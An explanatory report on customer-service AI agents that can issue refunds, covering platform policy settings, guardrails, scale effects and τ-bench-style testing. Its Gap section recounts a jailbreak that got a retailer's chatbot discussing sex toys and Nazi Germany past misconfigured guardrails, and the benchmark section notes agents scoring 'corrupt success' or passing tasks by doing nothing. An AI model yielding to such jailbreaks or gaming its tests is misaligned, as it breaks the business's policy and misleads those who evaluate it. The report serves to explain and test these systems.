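# Customer-facing AI agents that act in a business's systems: guardrails, policy settings and oversight at scale

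## What are these agents, and who decides what they may do?

A customer-facing AI agent is software that talks with a firm's customers and can take actions for the firm, such as looking up an order, changing a booking or issuing a refund. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that generates a reply to the text it receives. Customers encounter these agents in messaging apps, on websites and on the phone.

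Automated chat long predates these agents, but earlier chatbots mostly followed scripts. A programmer decided in advance which keyword or button led to which reply, and staff dealt with the rest. A language model can respond to requests that nobody foresaw, which makes the agent more useful but harder to predict. Suppliers have since connected these models to the systems in which firms keep orders, payments and appointments. Naomi Gleit, head of product at Meta, told Reuters in June 2026 of the company's new business agent, "We actually want it to be able to complete the payment" (*Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

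The business that deploys an agent to its customers has a policy, which is a set of written rules on what the agent may do, for whom, and which steps must come first. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to keep the agent within that policy.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shoe shop runs an agent on WhatsApp. Its policy allows refunds for damaged goods if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. The refund goes to the card used for the order, and only after the customer confirms it. Staff handle any refund above $200. A customer writes, "my shoes arrived damaged, I want my money back."

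The model inside the agent cannot reach the shop's order database or its payment service. It only generates text. The platform, meaning the company and software with which the shop built the agent, closes that gap. It gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and some fields to fill in; a refund tool might need an order number and an amount. When the model generates a request in that form, which is a tool call, the platform's software carries it out through a connector, a configured link to the outside system, and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then generates another tool call or a reply to the customer. A read call fetches data and a write call changes something. The refund goes like this:

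1. The message arrives. The platform combines it with the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and the list of tools, and sends the whole to the model. It also has to establish who is writing, perhaps from the phone number. If it gets this wrong, everything that follows happens on another person's account.
2. The model reads the policy, either in full or as passages that a search has picked out of the shop's documents. If the search returns last year's version, with a 60-day limit, the shop pays refunds that it no longer owes.
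3. The agent makes a read call to the order system, which returns the item, the price of $120, a delivery date 12 days ago and the last digits of the card. A wrong order number can bring up a stranger's purchase, and the agent may then repeat the stranger's name and address in the chat. Nothing in the shop's records has changed, but private data has leaked.
4. The model compares these facts with the policy. Twelve days is within the limit and $120 is below the sum that needs a member of staff. The damage itself rests on the customer's word unless the shop asks for a photo. A mistake here can cost the shop the price of a pair of shoes that someone wore for three weeks, or leave an honest customer with a refusal.
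5. The agent asks the customer to confirm a refund of $120 to the card. This gives the customer a chance to correct a wrong amount, although a dishonest customer has no reason to object to one that is too high.
6. The agent makes a write call to the payment system, and the money leaves. The amount may be $1,200 instead of $120. The money may go to an account that the customer named in the chat. Or the payment system may be slow to respond, so that the agent sends the request again and the shop pays twice.
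7. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way and makes another write call, to the helpdesk, to close the ticket. If the payment failed and the ticket closes anyway, the customer has no money and no member of staff has a reason to look.

The money goes out at step 6, but the error that causes a bad refund can occur at any of the five earlier steps. For example, a payment request for $120 to a valid card looks normal even if it is for the wrong order.

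### Wrong answers and wrong actions

An agent answers wrongly when it tells a customer something false, for example that the shop accepts claims for 60 days. It acts wrongly when it makes a tool call the policy forbids or omits one the policy requires.

A false answer usually does harm only once somebody relies on it, and a second message can often correct it. It can still be expensive, since the business may have to honour what its agent promised. A wrong write call takes effect at once. The shop can try to recover the $1,200, but someone has to notice the error first, and a reviewer who reads only the conversation may miss it because "your refund is on its way" reads the same whatever sum went out.

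Actions therefore need controls that inspect the tool call before it takes effect. In one respect this is easier than checking answers, which can be false in many ways. A refund request has an order number and an amount, and a program can compare the amount with the price. The bluntest control is to withhold the connector. An agent with no link to the payment system cannot issue a refund, though it can still disclose a customer's address if it can read the order records.

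Where the shop does connect the payment system, it can use several kinds of guardrail. It can write an instruction, "never refund more than the customer paid", and rely on the model to follow it. It can have the platform enforce the same rule with a deterministic check, ordinary code that gives the same result for the same inputs. This check rejects the $1,200 request however persuasive the customer was. A supervisor model is a second AI model that reviews replies or tool calls before they take effect. It can judge matters that are hard to put into code, such as whether the customer really agreed to the refund, but it can be wrong. A monitor reviews conversations automatically afterwards, so it cannot stop the payment, but it may reveal that the agent has been accepting late claims all week. A handoff transfers the conversation to a person or to the business's own software, and the shop's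 policy requires one above $200.

The shop can also test the agent before customers use it, in simulations where another AI model plays the customer. One successful run proves little, because the same request can produce a different result the next time. The shop can therefore measure pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all of k repeated attempts.

### Who has a say

The model developer is the company that trained the language model. It shapes the model's general behavior through training, including which requests the model refuses. It wants a model that many firms will pay to use and that causes no scandal at any of them, but it does not know about the shoe shop's 30-day limit.

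The platform decides which tools, settings and checks exist, and also which businesses may have an agent. The Meta Business Agent Platform excludes finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services, and admits only businesses in countries that Meta has authorised, according to its overview of the platform (Meta, 2026). Other platforms have different rules. The US insurer Guardian Life will use agents from Sierra, which specialises in customer service, to handle about one million calls a year about dental benefits, along with payments and claim checks, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Meta would probably exclude an insurer that wanted the same service, however careful the insurer's own policy.

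How platforms are paid also affects what they want from the agent. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described a mix of subscriptions and charges by volume, and expected more of these products to work like Meta's advertising, where businesses pay only when Meta achieves results for them. Charging for results ties the platform's income to something the business cares about, but it also makes that income depend on how a result is defined. For example, a platform paid for each conversation settled without staff would earn nothing when the agent handed a customer to staff, even if that was the right outcome.

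The business writes the policy, chooses the connectors and decides when staff step in. It wants more sales, lower costs and its rules kept, but these aims can conflict. Examining every damage claim keeps honest customers waiting, but paying every claim invites false ones. Meta offered investors the example of Movida, a Brazilian car-rental company whose agent handles a WhatsApp booking from the choice of vehicle through to payment, in as few as three messages for returning customers. Movida reported that daily bookings through WhatsApp rose 44% on the same period a year earlier, and that the agent settled 85% of conversations there without human help. The second figure is called a resolution rate, and it depends on how the platform defines a settled conversation. Both are Movida's own figures for a single month, and neither shows how many of the bookings were correct.

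The customer wants a quick refund and does not want strangers to see the order. Customers have no settings to adjust and can influence the agent only through what they write, but their messages go into the same model as the policy. Most customers are honest, but some will report damage that never happened, and a few will write messages designed to make the agent ignore its instructions.

In principle, the business can allow only what the platform supports, and the customer can get only what the business allows. In practice, there are gaps. If the shop's policy doesn't specify whether a crushed shoebox counts as damage, the decision depends on what the model generates, and two customers with the same complaint may be treated differently on the same day.

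One company can also fill more than one role. Meta trains its own models, runs the platform and owns the messaging apps where the conversations take place. A business that builds on Sierra and talks to its customers over WhatsApp deals with different companies for the models, the platform and the messaging app.

### The market in 2026

Meta launched its business agent worldwide on 3 June 2026. In *Be There for Every Customer With Meta Business Agent*, Meta (2026) announced a ready-made agent that a business of any size can set up within minutes, free at first and later by subscription, and a separate Business Agent Platform for firms that want to build their own. The platform connects to hundreds of systems, including the online-shop software Shopify and the helpdesk Zendesk. Meta said larger businesses would get "controls, guardrails, and measurement" to define rules. It did not describe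 those controls in the announcement or report how often an agent breaks a rule.

Meta said that more than one million businesses were already using a Meta Business Agent. Quartz (2026) traced that number to pilot programmes in India, Mexico and Brazil, and according to BNN Bloomberg those businesses were using earlier chatbot versions of the product. By late July, Meta reported that more than one million businesses were using the agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. Neither count separates agents that can change data in a business's systems from agents that only answer questions, so it is unknown how many could move money by mistake.

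Meta has widened its plans since the launch. In mid-September it made it easier for brands to set up third-party AI agents on WhatsApp without much coding knowledge (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds simplified third-party AI support to WhatsApp*). On 28 September it started a Meta Enterprise Platform, which it hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run (Meta, 2026). In *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*, Estrada (2026) quotes Li as expecting the opportunity to "develop over multiple years".

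Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, offers agents under the name Agentforce. In June it launched a Help Agent for customer service (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment*). In early December it reported handling 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated measure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*). That total includes other AI features as well as agents, so it is a poor measure of conversations with customers. Sierra, Intercom, Zendesk and Decagon also sell customer-service agents, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply tools for building them alongside their cloud services. Dynamic Business' November buyer's guide, *The complete guide to AI-native customer support platforms in 2026* (2026), lists 44 products.

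The research firm Gartner predicts that AI agents will manage over 60% of large firms' customer-service interactions from start to finish by 2028, up from 20% in 2026. Meta quotes this forecast on its WhatsApp Business sales site, and the forecast is better evidence of sellers' expectations than of the actual outcome.

### What scale adds

Suppose an agent handles 999 out of 1,000 refund requests correctly. A shop with 50 requests a month would see about one mistake every 20 months and could reasonably call the agent reliable. At one million requests a year, roughly the volume of Guardian's dental calls, the same agent would make 1,000 mistakes a year, or nearly three a day.

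The mistakes would also be similar. Ten clerks who misunderstand a rule tend to do so in different ways, and a colleague may notice. An agent that misreads the 30-day limit can repeat the error in every conversation until someone changes the instructions. Customers can make this worse by sharing wording that gets them an undeserved refund, because it will work for others too.

A business may also run many agents. In September, Salesforce introduced seven prebuilt ones for sales, service, commerce and back-office work, on software that lets them pursue a goal over weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*). A business using several agents has to enforce its refund limit in every one that can reach the payment system, and a task may outlast the policy under which it began. A platform serving a million businesses will have many small shops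 with nobody to write tests, and its default settings are in effect their policy.

Each language an agent uses adds to the testing a business has to do. Meta promises replies in customers' local languages, but a shop that has tested its refund rule only in English has no evidence of how its agent applies the rule in Portuguese.

The shoe shop then extends its limit to 60 days for Christmas and cuts it back in January. An agent on Meta's platform can draw on business information, FAQs, websites and uploaded files, and any of these may still state the old limit. A developer may also replace the model with a newer version while the shop's policy stays the same, and the shop's tests of the old version are then no longer enough to predict how the agent will behave.

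## What can a business set, and what does the platform fix?

The shoe shop's 30-day limit could go in at least five places on the Meta Business Agent Platform: a form about the business, a list of questions and answers, an uploaded document, a website that the agent draws on, or written instructions to the agent. In all five, the model reads the limit as text. Meta names these settings in its overview of the platform. 360dialog, which resells access to WhatsApp's interface for businesses, describes them in more detail in *3. Configure your Agent*, which also gives sample entries and lists the problems the company found while testing the agent.

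### Where a rule can go

The business information form has six fields, including return policy, delivery and payment methods, and the shop cannot add more. Facts that don't fit can go into FAQ entries, each with one question and one answer. The agent retrieves each entry separately, so an answer that refers to another entry may reach the customer incomplete. 360dialog advises against adding more than a few hundred entries, because that makes it harder for the agent to pick the right one.

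The shop can upload files of up to 100 MB, but the agent gets an error when it tries to read CSV files, which store a table as plain text, or tables inside PDFs. A shop that keeps its refund periods in a table by product type would have to retype them as FAQs. The shop can also give the platform a website address, and the platform then collects the pages. Sometimes the collection succeeds but yields nothing the agent can use, so somebody has to check the result.

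Skills, which Meta now calls agent instructions, set the agent's tone and priorities and can lay out a process in steps. Each skill has a title, a description of when it applies and up to 20,000 characters of instructions. The agent uses the description to decide whether a skill is relevant. If the description mentions only refunds and a customer writes that a shoe's sole has come off, the agent might never apply the skill, even if its instructions are clear. 360dialog says the agent can send duplicate or inconsistent replies when two skills are both meant to go first, and recommends using a single skill with ordered steps.

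To set up a connector, the shop enters its system's web address and login method, then defines each tool with a name, a description and a request format. Vague descriptions are the main reason agents call a tool at the wrong time or not at all. The shop can also have the platform insert the customer's WhatsApp number into a request, so the agent does not need to ask for it.

The handoff settings are a switch and a fixed message. Zernio's *Meta Business Agent*, a guide from another reseller, adds that the agent hands over automatically when it is unsure or when the customer asks for a person. Neither guide describes a field for a handoff rule such as "above $200", so the shop has to write that rule into a skill. After handing over a chat, the agent stops answering it, so the shop needs staff who can take over.

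Finally, the shop can restrict the agent to customers on an allowlist before opening it to everyone, as 360dialog's *5. Go live* recommends. The allowlist holds at most 20 entries for each phone number, according to 360dialog's *Known limitations*. If 20 testers make five refund requests each, an agent that gets one request in 1,000 wrong has only about a 10% chance of making any mistake. Even an agent that gets one in 100 wrong would make no mistakes more than a third of the time. An allowlist can therefore expose obvious faults, but it is too small to show that an agent is reliable.

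To test at larger volumes, the shop can send the agent up to about 500 artificial messages an hour. It can also define scenarios that the platform scores, and 360dialog's *4. Test your Agent* recommends rerunning them after every change to the settings. If something goes wrong after release, the shop can switch the agent off or return to the allowlist without losing its settings, as 360dialog's *6. Roll out to everyone* explains.

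### A refund policy as the shop would enter it

The table below shows how the shop might enter its policy for damaged goods. The wording is invented, but the settings come from 360dialog's guide.

| Setting | What the shop enters | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Business information: return policy | "We refund damaged goods if you report the damage within 30 days of delivery." | Text that the model reads |
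| FAQ | "My shoes arrived damaged. Can I get my money back?" "Yes, if you tell us within 30 days of delivery. We refund the card you paid with." | Text that the model reads |
| Skill: description | "Apply when a customer reports damage or a fault, or asks for money back." | Text that the model uses to decide whether the skill applies |
| Skill: instructions | "Look up the order. If delivery was more than 30 days ago, explain that the period has ended. If the price is above $200, hand off. Otherwise state the amount and the card, and ask the customer to confirm. Issue the refund only after a clear yes. Never refund more than the customer paid." | Text that the model reads |
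| Tool: look up an order | A read call to the order system, with the customer's phone number inserted | The platform inserts the number; the model decides when to call |
| Tool: issue a refund | A write call to the payment system, with an order number and an amount. "Use only after the customer has confirmed." | The shop fixes the address of the request; the description is text |
| Handoff | On. "A colleague will take over this chat." | The platform sends this exact message |

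The 30 days, the $200, the choice of card and the customer's confirmation are all text instructions. The agent will probably follow them most of the time, but nothing in these settings stops a refund request that breaks them. The fields in 360dialog's *Create a connector tool* are a name, a description and whether the customer must log in. The configuration guide adds the definition of the request. Neither page shows a field for setting a maximum amount or requiring a person's approval before a tool call.

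Other suppliers do offer such a field. Under Oracle's *API Endpoint Calling Tool Guidelines for Generative AI Agents*, a business can use the file that defines a tool to mark an operation as requiring approval. On Meta's platform, the shop would have to build the limit into its own payment system, which could reject any request from the agent above $200. The shop could also leave out the refund tool and let the agent collect the facts for a member of staff.

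Meta does enforce a cap on the agent's usage. The shop can limit the number of turns the agent takes or the number of tokens, the small pieces of text used to measure a language model's usage. 360dialog's *Models* lists periods of one, seven, 14 or 30 days for these caps. Zernio puts the price at about 4 to 5 US cents per message, so 10,000 messages would cost the shop about $400 to $500. When the agent reaches the cap, it finishes its turn, stops replying and hands the conversation to a person until the next period begins. The cap protects the shop from a large bill for messages but doesn't limit how much money the agent refunds, and it could send a weekend's worth of customers to staff all at once.

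### What Meta decides

Meta excludes some sectors, from finance and health to alcohol and matrimony services. It applies the exclusions to the business's WhatsApp account, which must have a valid category in its profile, regardless of what the agent would do. An insurer can't use an agent even to announce its opening hours, but a car-rental company can use one that takes payments. The exclusions keep agents out of fields where bad advice can do serious harm and special laws often apply, but they don't make payments safer in the remaining sectors.

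360dialog's *1. Check Eligibility* records that Meta used to list the sectors it allowed and later switched to listing those it excludes. The change admits businesses that neither list mentions, such as language schools, which were previously ineligible. Jelou, another reseller, still listed five allowed sectors (automotive, consumer packaged goods, professional services, retail and travel) on a page it had partly checked in August 2026, although Meta's overview had already listed the exclusions in July.

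Neither the account nor the business that owns it may be under a WhatsApp restriction or ban, and the business must also meet Meta's trust and verification requirements. The phone number must run through WhatsApp's API, not the WhatsApp Business app, and no rival messaging product may be active on it. The ready-made agent in the app is also called Meta Business Agent but has separate eligibility rules, according to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users*. A business can check its number through the platform and, since a fix in October 2026, gets a written explanation if the number is ineligible. 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent Eligibility* warns that a new category or a change in the account's standing can reverse the result.

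Someone with access to the business's Meta account must then accept Meta's AI terms. According to 360dialog's *2. Enable your agent*, the agent is locked until they do. WhatsApp's messaging policy also applies, and WhatsApp may limit or remove a business's access if the business breaks it.

Meta also reviews what the business writes. If an FAQ, a skill or an interactive message (an instruction to reply with a button, list or image) may break Meta's policies, the platform can reject it with an error. Skills also go through an additional automated review. If a skill fails this review, the platform still saves it and reports that it has been created, but marks it as blocked, and the agent never applies it. The shop could see its refund rule on the screen and not realise that the agent was working without it. 360dialog therefore tells businesses to check a skill's status after every edit.

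The most common reason for a block is text that asks for or mentions sensitive personal data, such as a date of birth or national identity number. This rule protects customers from giving such data away in a chat, but it also means that a business that checks customers' identity by date of birth over the phone needs another method on WhatsApp.

### The launch announcement and the documentation

Meta's June announcement said that its developer platform supported Messenger and Instagram as well as WhatsApp. However, the overview Meta updated in July describes an agent on WhatsApp only, and WhatsApp is the only channel in the usage reports that 360dialog documents. The ready-made agent for smaller businesses does run on Messenger and Instagram. A firm that wanted to apply one set of rules across all three apps through the developer platform would have found no documented way to do so.

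The announcement also promised connections to hundreds of systems. In 360dialog's guide, the business defines each connector itself, one tool at a time. In November the platform still did not accept connectors built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software, though many of Meta's partners had asked for it. 360dialog's *API Ref* already lists a command for refreshing MCP tools, so support may be close. Until MCP is supported, a business whose order system already works with other agents through it has to describe the same operations again for Meta.

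Meta promised that the agent would reply in customers' local languages, but 360dialog found that it does not always do so. 360dialog recommends reinforcing the language requirement in the agent's skills. The handoff message stays in the language the business wrote it in, so a Portuguese speaker may get an English message when the agent hands off the conversation.

Some of the gaps closed quickly. During the autumn Meta replaced vague error messages with specific ones, and 360dialog lists other early problems as resolved, including test messages that went unanswered until the agent was open to every customer. The agent once could not send pictures reliably, but it now can through interactive messages. In November 360dialog still described the product as in early access. Its introductory page, *Meta Business Agent*, warns that Meta is still defining parts of the billing, handoff and file handling.

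Meta promised "guardrails" in June, a term that could have meant many things. The controls in the later documentation are written instructions, Meta's review of those instructions, a small allowlist, tests and a cap on usage. These are useful, but none of them checks a refund against the shop's policy before the money is sent.

### What a business may tell the model to do

The model's training also limits what a business can instruct an agent to do. The model developers OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on whose instructions their models should follow, and a platform that builds on one of these models takes on that developer's rules too. Meta trains its own models, so neither document applies to the agents on its platform.

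OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025 version) ranks instructions by their origin. Root rules, which OpenAI sets and nobody else can override, rank highest. System-level rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, come next, followed by instructions from the developer and then the user. "Developer" means a firm that builds something with the model, so it covers both the platform and the business, while the user is the customer. If a shop's instructions limit refunds to 30 days and a customer tells the agent to allow 90, the model should follow the shop. Text from a file or a tool has no authority by default, so the model should treat a comment in an order record as information, even if somebody has phrased it as a command.

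Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the model should treat an operator, such as a business deploying it, roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. It should follow reasonable instructions even when no reason is given. For example, an airline might tell the model not to discuss the weather. A new employee given this seemingly odd instruction would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to predict delays. The model should give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do.

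An operator may narrow what the model does for customers but may not direct it to work against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, the model should still tell customers what it cannot help with, so they can seek help elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

The shoe shop may therefore write, "Offer an exchange before you offer a refund." Some customers would rather have the refund at once, but the instruction does them little harm and they can still insist. The shop may not write, "Tell customers that the refund period has ended, whatever the delivery date." This would use the agent to deceive people out of money the shop owes them. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should refuse because the operator is working against the user. OpenAI's document also forbids the model to act illegally, and such a lie would break consumer law in many countries.

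Many cases fall in between. A shop could tell the agent to offer an exchange, then a voucher, then a larger voucher, and to mention refunds only if the customer asks a fourth time. Each offer is legitimate, but together they may wear down a customer who is entitled to a refund.

A more basic difficulty is that the model has no independent information about the shop's obligations. If the law gives customers 30 days to return goods and the shop enters "10 days" in the return-policy field, the model will repeat the false figure to every customer, because the entry looks like an ordinary fact about the business and contains no instruction to deceive anyone. Training a model to refuse harmful instructions offers some protection against a business that spells out its bad intentions, but very little against one that enters false information. Both documents also state only what the developers want.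 They contain no figures on how often a model refuses the instructions it should refuse, so a business or regulator would need to run tests to find out.

### Many agents, one policy

On Meta's platform, each phone number has its own settings. A chain of 40 shoe shops, each with its own WhatsApp number, would have 40 copies of the refund policy. Whenever head office changed the refund limit, someone would have to update all 40.

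Large firms usually want software like this to have roles, so that a shop assistant can correct the opening hours but not the refund limit. They also want a version history that shows the agent's rules on the day of a disputed refund, approval by a second person for important changes, and shared rules that a branch can vary only where head office permits. 360dialog's *API Ref* lists commands for reading and changing the settings, running tests and retrieving records of conversations, but none for any of these four features.

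The chain can build the missing parts itself by keeping the policy in its own files, with a history and an approval step, and running a program that copies each approved version to all 40 numbers. 360dialog's guide suggests several ways such a program could go wrong. If two people change the same number's settings at once, the platform may refuse one of the changes and save nothing. Updating an FAQ can change its identifying code, so a retry with the old code fails even though the first attempt worked. One branch's refund skill might be blocked while the other 39 are active. The program should therefore read all the settings back after each update and compare them with the approved text.

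A branch in a country where the law gives customers 90 days needs an exception to the shared refund rule. It would be safer for the chain's program to combine the rule and the exception into one text before sending it than to keep the shared refund skill and add another for that branch. A second skill would give the agent two different limits on the same subject, which is the kind of conflict that 360dialog warns about. Someone must also change the return-policy field and any FAQ that mentions the limit.

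Boomi, which sells tools for connecting business systems, also documents some of these controls. According to its *Creating an API tool*, an employee needs an administrator or developer role, or a custom role with suitable privileges, to create, edit or deploy an agent. This keeps most staff away from the settings. But the same roles cover both editing and deploying, so a role alone would not stop an employee from releasing a change that no colleague had seen.

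Ada, which sells customer-service agents, describes test runs that check the agent's behaviour before a change goes live. Staff can run all the billing tests with one written request, and Ada's *Test agent responses* gives an example of removing outdated tests after a refund policy changes. If the shop extends its refund limit to 60 days and nobody updates the tests, the agent will fail them for correctly following the new policy.

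Intercom, whose customer-service agent is called Fin, lets a business restrict a connector to certain types of user. Intercom's *Create a data connector* describes another setting, which determines whether Fin can use the connector directly or only within workflows. Direct use is off by default. If an employee adds a connector and forgets about this setting, Fin has too little access and somebody will soon complain. If direct use were on by default, the same mistake would give Fin more access than anyone intended, and it might go unnoticed for months. Salesforce's Agent Script also reduces how much depends on the model's reading of text, by letting a business write some of an agent's steps as fixed logic.

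Businesses are also starting to use AI to write the settings. An AI assistant can read the shop's website and documents, draft the business information, FAQs and skills, and enter them in the platform. 360dialog's *Onboarding options* recommends this for speed, with the business reviewing the drafts. An AI tool cannot accept Meta's terms. For a small shop, this may well produce better settings than a busy owner would write. But the assistant can also copy an outdated limit from an old web page into an official instruction, with only a quick look by the owner to catch it.

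### The Gap case

In December 2025 users got the customer-service chatbot of the clothing retailer Gap to talk about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The chatbot ran on software from Sierra, which apologised to Gap, The Information reported. Sierra's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, blamed a "bad actor" who had been trying to jailbreak the agents of more than a dozen clients (get them to break their own rules). Sierra's abuse-detection system had stopped every attempt except those against Gap. It failed there because the agent's guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured", Whetstone said, according to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*. Sierra corrected the settings, and the chatbot stayed online.

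If this account is right, the same protection worked for a dozen or so businesses and failed for Gap because of how someone had set it up. A better model or detector would not have helped Gap, which already had access to a detector that worked elsewhere. A business can't tell from a platform's brochure whether the safeguards it describes are switched on for its own agent.

The account comes from Sierra, though, which had an interest in describing the failure as an isolated mistake. Sierra did not say which setting was wrong, how long it had been wrong, or whether its own staff or Gap's were responsible. Chai, in *The Gap incident*, disputes that anyone needed skill to get past the restrictions and writes that users just asked off-topic questions. Chai also has an interest, because he works in marketing for a rival supplier. Still, The Information's reporters got similar results elsewhere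 with ordinary questions. The chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, advised them on how much vodka to buy for a party of 20. A language model can discuss almost anything, so an agent stays on the subject of a business's products only if something restricts it.

Settings can also cause problems when they work as written. According to CX Foundation (2026), the supermarket chain Woolworths traced odd replies from its agent, Olive, to part of a script that its staff had written to make the agent more personable, and removed that part. The cause was an instruction about tone whose effects the staff had not foreseen, rather than an attack or a safeguard that failed to load.

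Gap was somewhat embarrassed but apparently lost no money directly, because the agent only gave answers it should not have given. A similar lapse in the settings of an agent with a refund tool could lose money from the first conversation. It could also be harder to notice, because customers post off-topic replies online but have every reason to keep quiet about a refund they were not owed. If Chai is right that plain questions were enough, Sierra could have found the fault by sending one off-topic message to each client's agent after every change to its settings.

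## How reliably do agents follow written rules, and how are they tested?

Most of the rules in the shoe shop's settings reach the agent as text, so the shop has to test the agent to find out how often it follows them. Researchers and platforms mainly use simulations, after which a program or another model examines what the agent did for the simulated customer.

### How a test works

The best-known tests of this kind belong to the τ-bench family. The Greek letter tau stands for "tool, agent, user". Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set out the method at Sierra. Applied to the shoe shop, it would go like this:

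1. The tester fills a copy of the order database with invented records, including a $120 pair of shoes delivered 12 days ago.
2. The tester writes a brief for the model that plays the customer: "Your shoes arrived with a split sole. You want your money back. You don't have the order number to hand."
3. The agent receives the shop's policy and tools but not the brief.
4. The two models exchange messages until the customer has finished. The agent makes read and write calls to the copied database as it would to the real one.
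5. A program compares the final database with the state that the tester has marked as correct, which is one refund of $120 to the original card and no other change. If the customer also needed a piece of information, the program searches the agent's replies for it.

This comparison takes few resources and gives the same result every time. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent sounded, so an agent that apologizes warmly but refunds the wrong card gets no credit.

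However, the final database doesn't show how the agent reached that result. If an agent issues the right refund without asking the customer to confirm it, the agent will pass even though it broke the shop's policy. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and proposes separate checks on what the agent did and on what it told the customer about the policy.

An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the policy forbids what the customer wants and the correct final state is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ends every conversation at once passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The better of two results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton University leaderboard, is 36%. A score on these tasks is therefore hard to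 interpret without an idle agent's score for comparison.

### One success or several in a row

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if the agent completes it correctly in all k attempts. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

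C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The tester then averages the result over all tasks. For example, suppose the agent passes a task in four runs out of five, and the tester wants pass^4. There are five ways to pick four of the five runs, and only one of them leaves out the failure, so the estimate is 1/5, or 20%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power would give 41%. On average that shortcut overstates reliability, because a lucky set of runs raises the answer by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

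If an agent has a true success rate of 90% on every task and its attempts are independent, it passes all four attempts on about 66% of tasks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But an agent can also average 90% by always succeeding on most tasks and rarely or never succeeding on a few. The table compares three agents with the same average.

| Where the failures fall | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
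| Evenly: 90% success on every task | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| Unevenly: 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| All on hard tasks: always right on nine in ten, always wrong on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when failures are spread evenly across tasks and rises as they cluster. Clustered failures are easier for a business to handle. If the shoe shop's agent always fails when an order contains two pairs and only one is damaged, the shop can send those requests to staff. If the agent fails one time in ten at random, the shop can't predict which requests to send. But customers with those two-pair orders are worse off than they would be with random failures, because trying again won't help them.

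Pass^k measures how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats a task. Most customers ask only once, so their chance of good service is pass^1, though pass^k is easy to mistake for it. Each of the three agents in the table would get about 100 in every 1,000 similar requests wrong.

### From airline tickets to a bank's manuals

The 2024 benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as returns and changes to orders, and 50 airline tasks, such as rebookings and refunds. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) added technical support for mobile phones, in which customers have to do part of the work. If a phone has no data connection, the agent may need to enable roaming on the account while the customer turns off airplane mode. The model that plays the customer has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone. A program generated 2,285 tasks by combining small faults into larger problems and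 checking that each one had a solution. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks.

At launch, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of these telecom tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini 42% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Success was around 20 points higher when the agent controlled the phone itself, so guiding the customer accounted for much of the difficulty. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 99.3% and GPT-5.4 98.9%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a tracker of published results. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, a page in a Stanford database, now lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish good models from better ones.

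Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the benchmark fixes many of the older tasks and adds two harder settings, a bank and spoken conversations.

The banking test addresses a weakness of the earlier ones, which give the agent a single policy document and a full list of tools. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, instead wrote 698 documents about a fictional bank's products, fees and internal procedures, about 195,000 tokens in all. On average, each of the 97 tasks draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use each of another 51 only after finding the document that mentions it. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the policy for that card, together with its recent transactions, requires the agent to cancel it.

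The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, gives the model's pass^4 as 9.3%. Shi and colleagues report a best pass^4 of 13.4%, also for GPT-5.2 but with a different search tool, with which its pass^1 was slightly lower, at 24.7%. Both pass^4 figures are far above the 0.4% that a 25.5% success rate would have produced if all tasks had been equally hard, so GPT-5.2 evidently solved a small group of tasks repeatedly and failed most of the others nearly every time.

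Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the best score was 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, with a pass^4 of 26.8%. When the models received all 698 documents in their input at once, the best score was about 12%.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause:

- Poor searches and unfounded assumptions accounted for about 23%. Asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and never looked at other accounts.
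- Links between products accounted for about 14.5%. Agents recommended a savings account whose rate rises with a certain credit card, although another account paid more without one.
- The order of steps accounted for about 5%. The bank rejects any increase in a credit limit while a dispute is open, but agents handled the two requests in the order the customer made them.
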